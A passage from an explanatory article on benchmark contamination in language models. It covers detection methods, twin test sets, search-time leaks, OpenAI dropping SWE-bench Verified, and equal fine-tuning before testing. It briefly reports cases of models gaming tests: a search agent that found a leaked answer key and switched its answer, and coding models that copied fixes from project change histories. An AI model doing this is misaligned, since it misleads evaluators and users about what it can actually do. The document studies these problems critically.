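| Translation | James escribe dos veces por semana una carta de 3 páginas a 2 amigos distintos. |
| Derived problem | Ana posts a 5-page report to 3 colleagues once a month. |

Problems derived from benchmark items are a borderline case. A model that practises on them learns a method that also works on new problems, so this is close to training on the test task, which means choosing training data to suit a benchmark without using its items. Derived problems can also enter training data by accident. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) point out in *BAITBENCH* that test material can reach a model through other datasets built from a benchmark.

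A model that can search the web may find the answers while taking the test, even if it never trained on them.

### Searching the training text

Developers mostly look for runs of text that the corpus and the benchmark share. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024). Neither rule would detect the paraphrase in the table, because it shares no two consecutive words with the original sentence. Even a filter that looked for two-word matches would miss it, and that filter would flag practically every document in the corpus. String matching misses translations for the same reason. It also flags harmless text, such as the Wikipedia passages that reading tests quote.

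*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) mentions LLM Decontaminator, a tool for finding rephrased items, but it too needs access to the training data. Outsiders can look for test questions on the public web instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a search engine to find pages containing the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked whether Common Crawl had archived those pages. It found between 1 and 47 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. This method shows which questions a developer could have picked up from Common Crawl, but not which ones any developer kept after filtering, and it misses private collections.

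Sainz and colleagues run a public database of such findings. By June 2024 it held 566 reports on 91 evaluation datasets. The database counts any overlap as contamination, and the reports use different methods, so the total is a poor measure of how much scores were inflated.

### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) tests whether a model trained on an exact copy of a benchmark, without needing access to the training data. Most benchmarks are files of questions in an arbitrary order, so a model should assign the published order no higher probability than any other, unless it trained on the file and partly memorised which question follows which.

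The test works as follows:

1. Cut the file into blocks of neighbouring questions (50 blocks in the main experiments).
2. For each block, get the log probability that the model assigns to the text in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the block many times and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the figure for the published order, and check whether the differences are above zero, on average, by more than chance would explain.

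The last step gives a p-value, the probability of a preference at least this strong if the model had never seen the file. This method therefore has a known false alarm rate, unlike most detection methods.

To see how much exposure the test can detect, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most of about 1,000 questions. For test sets that appeared ten times or more, the largest p-value was about 2 in 100 billion. The three test sets that appeared once gave p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, which are no evidence of exposure. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

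They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The most suspicious result was Mistral's p-value of 0.001 on one science test, which is only borderline given about 30 comparisons. They had to leave out 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because their contamination test flagged those files even for models that could not have seen them, such as GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The questions in those files were presumably not in random order.

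The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the ordering test to benchmarks in many languages and flagged all but one of the models it tried. One of the flagged datasets, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If questions about the same passage are listed together, any competent model will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, whether or not it has seen the dataset.

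The ordering test misses paraphrases, translations, and exact copies of the examples in a different order. It also needs the model's log probabilities, which a company can decline to provide.

### Finishing a half-quoted question

Another method needs only the model's written answers. The tester gives the model the benchmark's name and the first part of a question, and asks it to continue. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, and the wording isn't easy to guess, it has almost certainly seen the question. Failure to reproduce the rest is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it. Oren and colleagues note that the method works only when the memorisation is strong enough to show up in the output, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model not to reveal its training text.

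In 2025 this method became important in a dispute over reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and rewards strengthen whatever it did in successful attempts. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so most of the gain apparently didn't depend on which answers were rewarded. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Shao and colleagues thought the training had brought out Qwen's existing habit of reasoning by writing code.

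Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave the same Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems compiled after Qwen2.5 came out, Qwen's rate fell to zero. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

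The completion rates are very strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. They don't prove that memorisation caused the gains from random rewards. The new arithmetic problems were unseen, but they are also a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, and random rewards might well bring out both a habit of writing code and memorised solutions. Still, a higher MATH-500 score for Qwen doesn't by itself show that a training method improves reasoning, and many papers of the time relied on that combination of model and benchmark.

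### A newly written twin of an old test

Recht and colleagues had checked ImageNet scores by collecting new photographs in the same way as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues did the same for GSM8k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write a new set of problems, GSM1k, without help from any language model. A model that had memorised GSM8k should do worse on the new problems.

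The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. The researchers matched the estimated number of steps per problem and the size of the answers, and discarded any problem for which a second person got a different answer. Of the 2,108 problems written, 1,205 remained. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Fourteen people working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, and so before GSM8k, each did about equally well on both sets.

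Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly all versions of Mistral and of Microsoft's Phi did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. On tests of this size, chance typically moves the difference between two scores by nearly 2 points, so a drop of 8 points is convincing, but a drop of 2 could easily be chance. A consistent drop across a whole family of models is better evidence than any single result.

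Even the models that dropped could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A twin test measures score inflation directly, whatever form the exposure took, but it doesn't identify the cause. If contamination were the whole explanation, the models that assigned GSM8k's wording the highest probability should have had the largest drops in score. The rank correlation between probability and drop was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops did not assign the wording an especially high probability. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on very similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8k, which is adaptive overfitting.

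*ConStat* (2024) tries to narrow down the cause with three comparisons. A reworded version of the test can show that a model does well only on the original wording. New questions can show that it does well only on the original questions, and a different benchmark that tests the same skill can show that it does well only on the original benchmark.

An easier method is to compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training data ends. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues recall that GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems in a sample from before 2021 and none in a sample of recent ones, although OpenAI had reported no contamination on that test. But such drops depend heavily on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues made two kinds of question from the same source material, one generated by a language model and the other fill-in-the-blank,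 and the two kinds produced very different patterns over time.

### Exposure that did not raise scores

Training on test questions may not raise a model's score. In the GSM1k study, the Llemma models assigned high probability to GSM8k's wording, and their developers had reported a few GSM8k problems in the training data, yet the models' accuracy barely dropped on the new problems. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* found significantly higher accuracy on contaminated questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but little effect in MMLU.

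It matters a great deal whether the training text included the answers. Some competitions publish their test texts without the answers and encourage entrants to train on them. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, measured whether this inflates scores. For 25 text classification tasks, he gave BERT and GPT-2 extra pretraining on either the unlabelled test texts or the same number of other texts from the same source. He then fine-tuned each model on 50 or 100 labelled examples and tested it.

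The extra pretraining raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points, but using the test texts themselves made no consistent difference. Their average effect was between −0.4 and +0.5 points in every version of the experiment. Mistral 7B, which Dubey tested with instructions alone, showed no inflation either. But both groups compared had seen text from the same source as the test. A model that had seen none would have scored lower, so he still thinks people need to know who trained on what. He also didn't study the effect of including test texts in a model's initial pretraining.

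A contamination flag can be correct but misleading. When he applied the ordering test to one of his models, a Mistral model trained on unlabelled test texts, the p-value was 0.015, low enough to flag it. The model had seen the texts, but its score was not measurably inflated.

Models can also forget test questions they saw in training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into the training text of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. When they trained models on the amount of text a common rule recommends for their size, repeating a question even a few times raised scores. When they trained on more than five times that amount, the effect of as many as 144 repetitions could disappear. Many current models are trained on at least that much text for their size. But forgetting takes further training, so models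 have much less time to forget questions they see in the last stages.

### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web can find test answers that were not in its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined three search agents made by Perplexity. The agents retrieved a copy of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, with its answers on about 3.4 per cent of its 2,500 questions. The copies came from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent compared its own answer with the published one and switched. Even when a benchmark's makers restrict access to their files, anyone with access can upload an open copy.

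Questions with leaked answers might simply be easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. Since these were only 3.4 per cent of the benchmark, the leak added about half a point to the total score. That is small, but Han and colleagues note that a single point can change the order at the top of this benchmark. Blocking one site doesn't solve the problem, because papers, blogs and other copies contain questions and answers too. (Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages in these tests.)

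Old medical benchmarks are much more exposed, because exam-preparation sites reprint their questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that an Alibaba agent retrieved pages containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another medical benchmark, MedQA.

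They put the resulting inflation at up to 4 points, but this figure is doubtful. It comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8 per cent on all of them and 20.8 per cent on those where no suspicious link turned up, a difference that matches the 4 points. But it retrieved the answer to only three of the 149, and the comparison works only if both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedMCQA the agent did better on questions without suspicious links, so by the same calculation leaks would have lowered its score by 3 points. Blocking the source and repeating the questions, as Han and colleagues did, is a much better test.

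Memory can also spoil a test of web search, if an agent can already answer the question and searches only to confirm its answer. The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) therefore cover obscure facts from the previous 90 days. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, every model answered fewer than 2 per cent of the questions correctly without web access.

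### OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real problem that somebody had already fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. It succeeds if its changes pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI produced the benchmark in August 2024 by having software engineers check tasks from an older collection, and it soon became a standard measure of coding ability.

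On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is that many tasks were faulty. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the task description didn't mention. The faulty tasks made up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that failed them all could score at most 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9.

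The other reason was contamination, which the faulty tasks had helped to expose. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. The model recalled in its written reasoning that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 rounds, trying different prompts to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's identification number.

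This leaves little doubt that all three had seen some of the tasks. The announcement doesn't estimate how many tasks they had seen or how much this raised their scores. The faulty tests lower scores and the exposure raises them, so it isn't clear whether the published scores were too high or too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and the best pass rate on the public part had reached 80.3 per cent. If both figures are right, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes passed. Artificial Analysis, a company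 that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Those histories were in the files the models had been given to work on.

Developers now also generate practice tasks for coding agents, and have to keep benchmark tasks out of these too. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,535 tasks, had a DeepSeek model solve each one twice, and trained a smaller model on 2,852 of the resulting records. They removed overlaps with benchmarks before training. Removing these overlaps is harder than cleaning ordinary text, because the tasks start from documentation, code repositories and reports of software problems, which benchmark makers also use, and two tasks built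 from the same bug report may share no sentences. If the DeepSeek model had memorised solutions to benchmark tasks, parts of them could also turn up in its work on other tasks, where developers would be unlikely to look for them.

### What a secret test requires people to trust

Developers can't accidentally collect an unpublished test from the web, and search agents can't look it up. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,001 pairs of true and false claims about 67 novels, nearly all from 2023 or 2024. They withheld most of the collection, partly because the books are under copyright and partly to stop developers from training on it, but published a sample about out-of-copyright classics to show what the claims were like. GSM1k was also kept secret at first, but its creators promised to release it by June 2025.

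Secrecy makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the tasks and solutions were public, and it found serious faults in more than half of the tasks it examined. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note that when a test is secret, outsiders depend on a single organisation's assessment unless the owner shows the test to a third party they trust.

The owner of a test, in turn, often has to trust the developers. Netflix could keep its ratings secret because entrants sent in predictions and Netflix scored them. But most leading language models run only on their developers' computers, so anyone who tests one has to send the questions to the developer. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this with GSM1k. They believed that companies don't usually train on such questions, but held back a small number of extra problems in case they were wrong. Keeping the answers secret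 gives little protection, since a company that stored the questions could pay people to solve them. The developer could instead give the model to the owner of the test, but would then have to trust the owner with its most valuable property.

Outsiders also have to trust that the owner hasn't shown the questions to a favoured developer, and that it limits how often developers can get a score. Without that limit, developers can adapt their models to the secret test, just as Kaggle's entrants could adapt theirs to the public ranking. A secret test can still help check a public one, because a model that does far better on the public test than on a secret test of the same skill gives outsiders good reason to ask its developer for the overlap figures.

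## Since 2023: comparing models that were prepared differently for the same test

Even if nobody has trained on a test's items, you can't tell from the scores why one entrant beat another. The organisers of the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, kept all their tests secret and still had this problem. Entrants trained a simulated agent to find food in a small arena, and could use any arenas they liked for training. The organisers then tested the agents on 300 arrangements of walls, ramps and boxes inspired by experiments on animals.

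*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) explains the difficulty using an example with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and Rainbow. Suppose one entrant trains PPO on one curriculum (a planned series of practice arenas), another trains Rainbow on a different one, and the PPO agent scores higher. Either the algorithm or the curriculum could be the reason, so the test compares "the entire package of algorithm and curriculum combined".

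They also measured how much a curriculum can matter by training two agents with the same algorithm and settings. One practised on randomly varied two-by-two mazes, the other in arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls. On two-by-two mazes, the first agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the second 64 per cent. On circular mazes, which neither had practised, they succeeded 41 and 39 per cent of the time. Anyone who saw only the two-by-two results without knowing how the agents had trained would have thought the first agent's learning method far better. Beyret and colleagues therefore wanted everyone who used the tests after they were published to disclose their training setup.

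Few language-model developers disclose theirs. They choose their own training data, and they know which benchmarks customers will look at.

### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task when training a model. Unlike contamination, it doesn't involve training on the test items. A model trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams will probably do better on MMLU even if it was never trained on an MMLU question.

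Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, since people want models that answer questions and practice helps. The problem is that some developers give their models much more practice than others do, and outsiders can't tell how much.

Some of this preparation is easy to recognise. Alibaba added instructions with answers to the pretraining text for its Qwen models, and Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining text for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Less obviously, Google and Meta chose the mixture of pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top tenth of the text.

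Searching the training data for copied test items would not detect this kind of preparation. Writing a fresh test doesn't help either, because the preparation also raises scores on new questions of the same kind.

### The same practice for 56 models

Outsiders can't undo a model's earlier preparation for a test, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning all the models on the same task data before testing them. With enough fine-tuning, differences in earlier preparation should no longer matter. The researchers compare this approach to what happened with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

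To test this, the researchers collected 56 base models, which are pretrained models that haven't been trained further to act as assistants. The models date from 2021 to mid-2024 and have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention training on test tasks around then.

Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the comparison has to allow for that. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, then fitted the formula

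A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above guessing when log C reaches c, and α sets how fast it rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8k. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks before retesting it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before retesting it on GSM8k. The advantage fell to 0.5 points on both, too little to distinguish from zero. Fine-tuning had improved the older models a great deal and the newer ones only slightly, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

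After the fine-tuning, models trained with more compute still scored higher, and the formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94 per cent.

The researchers also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8k, slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned the originals and the copies in the same way, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on both tests.

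### Knowledge or skill at multiple choice

The most convincing evidence against contamination as the main cause comes from changing how the questions are asked. ARC and HellaSwag, two other multiple-choice benchmarks, usually use a "cloze" format, in which the model isn't shown the list of options and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones with the same compute. When the researchers instead listed the options as A to D, as MMLU does, and asked for a letter, the newer models were about 12 points ahead on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag.

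Conversely, putting MMLU in the cloze format cut the newer models' advantage to 0.8 points. If they had memorised the questions, they should have kept some advantage however the options were presented. Apparently, they were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not know much more.

An invented example shows how unequal training on a test's format can reverse a ranking. On a test with four options per question, model A has learned the answers to 50 per cent of the questions and model B to 60 per cent. Both pick at random on the rest and get a quarter of those right. A was trained on multiple-choice questions and always picks the right letter for an answer it has learned. B wasn't, and picks the wrong letter for a quarter of the answers it has learned. A scores 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 per cent, and B scores 45 + 10 = 55 per cent. After the same training, B picks the right letter for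 every answer it has learned and scores 60 + 10 = 70 per cent, while A still scores 62.5 per cent.

In the real data, fine-tuning the 56 models equally changed their rank by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8k, and one model moved 21 places.

The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage before equal fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
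| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8k | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (hard tasks from BIG-bench) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (harder, with ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The makers of a public ranking had chosen GPQA and MuSR partly because they thought models had not yet been trained on them. Newer models still had an advantage over older ones on both tests, but it disappeared when all the models were given the same preparation.

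For MMLU Pro, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice questions were too different from the test questions, since most had four options. When they cut MMLU Pro's questions to four options, equal practice reduced the newer models' advantage from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. But this experiment can't rule out that newer models are also slightly better at hard problems for reasons other than practice.

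These results compare models with equal compute, so they don't mean that models had stopped improving. Developers kept using more compute to train models, and newer models needed less compute to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did about as well as Llama 2 with 70 billion, after a similar amount of pretraining compute.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On MMLU, all but the largest version of GPT-3 had done no better than guessing. Researchers call an ability emergent if models show no sign of it up to some scale and then improve sharply, in a way nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. Emergence worries people who want to predict what a large model will be able to do before training it.

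Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models repeatedly while fine-tuning them on practice questions. Before fine-tuning, MMLU accuracy began to rise above guessing at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the amount used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the open Pythia family. After fine-tuning on 64,000 questions, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the amount used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63 per cent of the variation in accuracy before fine-tuning and 95 per cent afterwards.

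The smaller models evidently had some relevant knowledge but couldn't use it in MMLU's format, which the larger ones had picked up from general text. The cloze format made the sharp rise in MMLU scores much smoother. In MMLU's own format, the rise stayed sharp even with the Brier score, which takes into account how much probability a model gives each option. This counts against a well-known earlier explanation, which attributed the sharp rise to scoring by accuracy, because accuracy gives no credit for coming close to the right answer.

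Giving every model the same fine-tuning on a task lowered the size at which scores rose above chance, but the smallest models still scored near chance. Developers can better predict a large model's score from those of small models if they fine-tune the small models on the task first.

### Rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks

Models had mostly kept the same ranking across ImageNet and similar datasets, but rankings of language models often conflict. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, investigated whether unequal preparation caused the conflicts.

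They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They tested every model as it was on each benchmark, then fine-tuned a separate copy on that benchmark's training set and tested the copy, making 1,464 copies in all.

They compared two rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

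| Comparison | Average tau, models as they were | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks with perplexity on new text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better about 76 per cent of the time, and 0.76 means 88 per cent. Agreement rose after fine-tuning for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, even benchmarks for the same skill often disagreed, so choosing one close to one's own purpose helped less than one might expect.

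The last row of the table covers perplexity, the measure that survived from the old train-test split. Zhang and colleagues computed it for each model on text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen because they were all older. Base models' perplexity before fine-tuning predicted their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning well, with a tau of 0.78. The tau was only 0.51 for models that had already been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Low perplexity was therefore a better sign of a base model's quality than it had appeared from the model's mixed benchmark scores.

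These results have two weaknesses. The researchers excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the higher agreement holds for benchmarks where fine-tuning works. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. After equal fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 70 per cent, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because larger, longer-trained models are better at nearly everything, which is little help in choosing between two models of the same size.

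### What equal fine-tuning can't do

Equal fine-tuning requires permission to train the model, but some companies offer their models only as a service and don't make fine-tuning easy. Zhang and colleagues say the problem then lies with the company, and hope this kind of testing will encourage companies to allow fine-tuning. Outsiders who can't train a model have to work from published scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing results across benchmarks to look for scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release.

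It also requires training data, and benchmarks since MMLU often come with very little. Zhang and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks include some. An evaluator could also change the result by choosing different training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

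Another drawback is the computing time: fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors, and testing them took about 400. Zhang and colleagues reply that if rankings agree, people need fewer benchmarks.

Wang and Heckel's method takes less compute and needs only one solved example. They first use reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the format. The model then answers each test question many times, and further training rewards its most common answer, without using the answer key. On a small Qwen model, testing took 6.6 times the usual compute, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. The rank correlation between two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.58 to 0.91, which supports the earlier findings with a different method.

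The method trains on the test questions, which the old split was meant to prevent. In a check for overfitting, models trained on half of MATH-500 were nearly as accurate on the other half. The method also rewards the most common answer, which is risky when a model starts out badly. On a medical benchmark, a model that was not given the solved example ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93 per cent of its responses. Nor does the method suit programming, because agreement between attempts is a poor guide to whether code is correct.

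The most basic objection is that most people use a model as delivered. If model B in the invented example confuses its letters, its users will get wrong letters, even if practice would fix this. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection. They recommend ordinary testing to judge whether a model is ready to use, and equal fine-tuning to judge its "potential", which matters more to a company that plans to adapt it.

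Fine-tuning all the models on the same data restores only part of what a common training set provided. Their pretraining text still differs, so a higher score may come from better text rather than a better learning method. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train the models on the same corpus from the start.

### Practice by reinforcement learning

Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, often on tasks in the same format as well-known benchmarks. Wang and Heckel applied their method to several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had trained further on mathematics. In published results, these versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. The average gap nearly vanished after Wang and Heckel applied their method to all the models, including the original.

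Much of MATH-500 had probably been in Qwen's training data, so the procedure may partly have brought out memorised solutions. But the results were similar for a Llama model, which originally scored 0.6 per cent on MATH-500, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 50.0. After the same procedure, they scored 40.5 and 46.3. The further training was useful, since a model that scores 0.6 per cent is of little practical use, but it had added much less mathematical ability than the scores before the procedure suggested. Models that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept their lead.

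For programming, the evidence conflicts. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested public models that others had trained on records of agents solving tasks like those in SWE-bench. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from one project, Django, so they wrote new tasks from Django's code. A model had to write a missing function, complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. The extra training did not generally improve results on these tasks or on a separate set of programming puzzles.

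Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, got better results with a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code. They used reinforcement learning on 1,700 newly written tasks, 1,000 in the format of SWE-bench and 700 in that of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Newer than the training tasks? | Solved before | Solved after |
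|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | No | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | No | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Yes | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Yes | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Yes | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Yes | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Some of these gains amount to only a few tasks (four on SWE-Marathon), but the combined improvement on the newer benchmarks is too large to attribute to chance. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks, so they have an interest in showing that such tasks help. They also didn't compare the result with the same amount of training on unrelated tasks.

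Both findings could be right. In all six benchmarks in the table, as in the training tasks, an agent has to finish a whole job, which a program then checks. Shibaev and colleagues asked for a single function and gave the model no tools. Mehta and colleagues read the records of newly solved tasks and found that the trained model had become better at meeting every stated requirement and at testing its own work. These habits would help with any whole job that a program checks, but much less with completing a half-written function.

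Training on one kind of task sometimes helps with quite different ones. Mehta and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, training on office tasks raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. *GlyphBench* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on 100 simple games with the same training on 100 mathematics or 100 programming problems, and the games helped most on a separate set of reasoning tasks.

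In robotics, *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) found much less transfer. Robots that reused lessons collected on one benchmark succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts at tasks from another, compared with 22 without the lessons. With lessons from other tasks in the second benchmark, they succeeded in as many as 33. Robots that had been shown the first benchmark's criteria for success did better on that benchmark, but not on the others.

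A simple way to check for narrow practice is to change a benchmark's tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with coding tasks, altering the requirements or the starting code, and the score of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. Testing a model that had never practised on such tasks would help show how much, but such a model may now be hard to find.

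## Since 2021: what a score on a separate benchmark says about other tasks

Even if no test question has leaked and every model has had the same practice, a separate benchmark differs from a matched test set because its questions don't come from the source that the models learned from. Often, no one could describe the source they do come from.

When a benchmark is separate from the training data, the generalisation gap has no direct counterpart. A language model's training error is a loss per token on web pages and books, while its test error is the share of exam questions it gets wrong, so the difference between them is meaningless. Developers can compare training loss with validation loss, but that gap measures generalisation in predicting text, not in answering questions.

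A low benchmark score is harder to explain without a score on held-out data from the training source to compare it with. Grother had held-out digits from both census staff and students, so he could separate the effect of harder handwriting from that of mismatched training. If a language model gets 60 per cent on a law test, nobody has a second set of law questions, held out from its training text, for comparison.

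### The population behind 198 questions

People can still put error bars on the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a test of n questions marked right or wrong, where s is the share that the model got right:

standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

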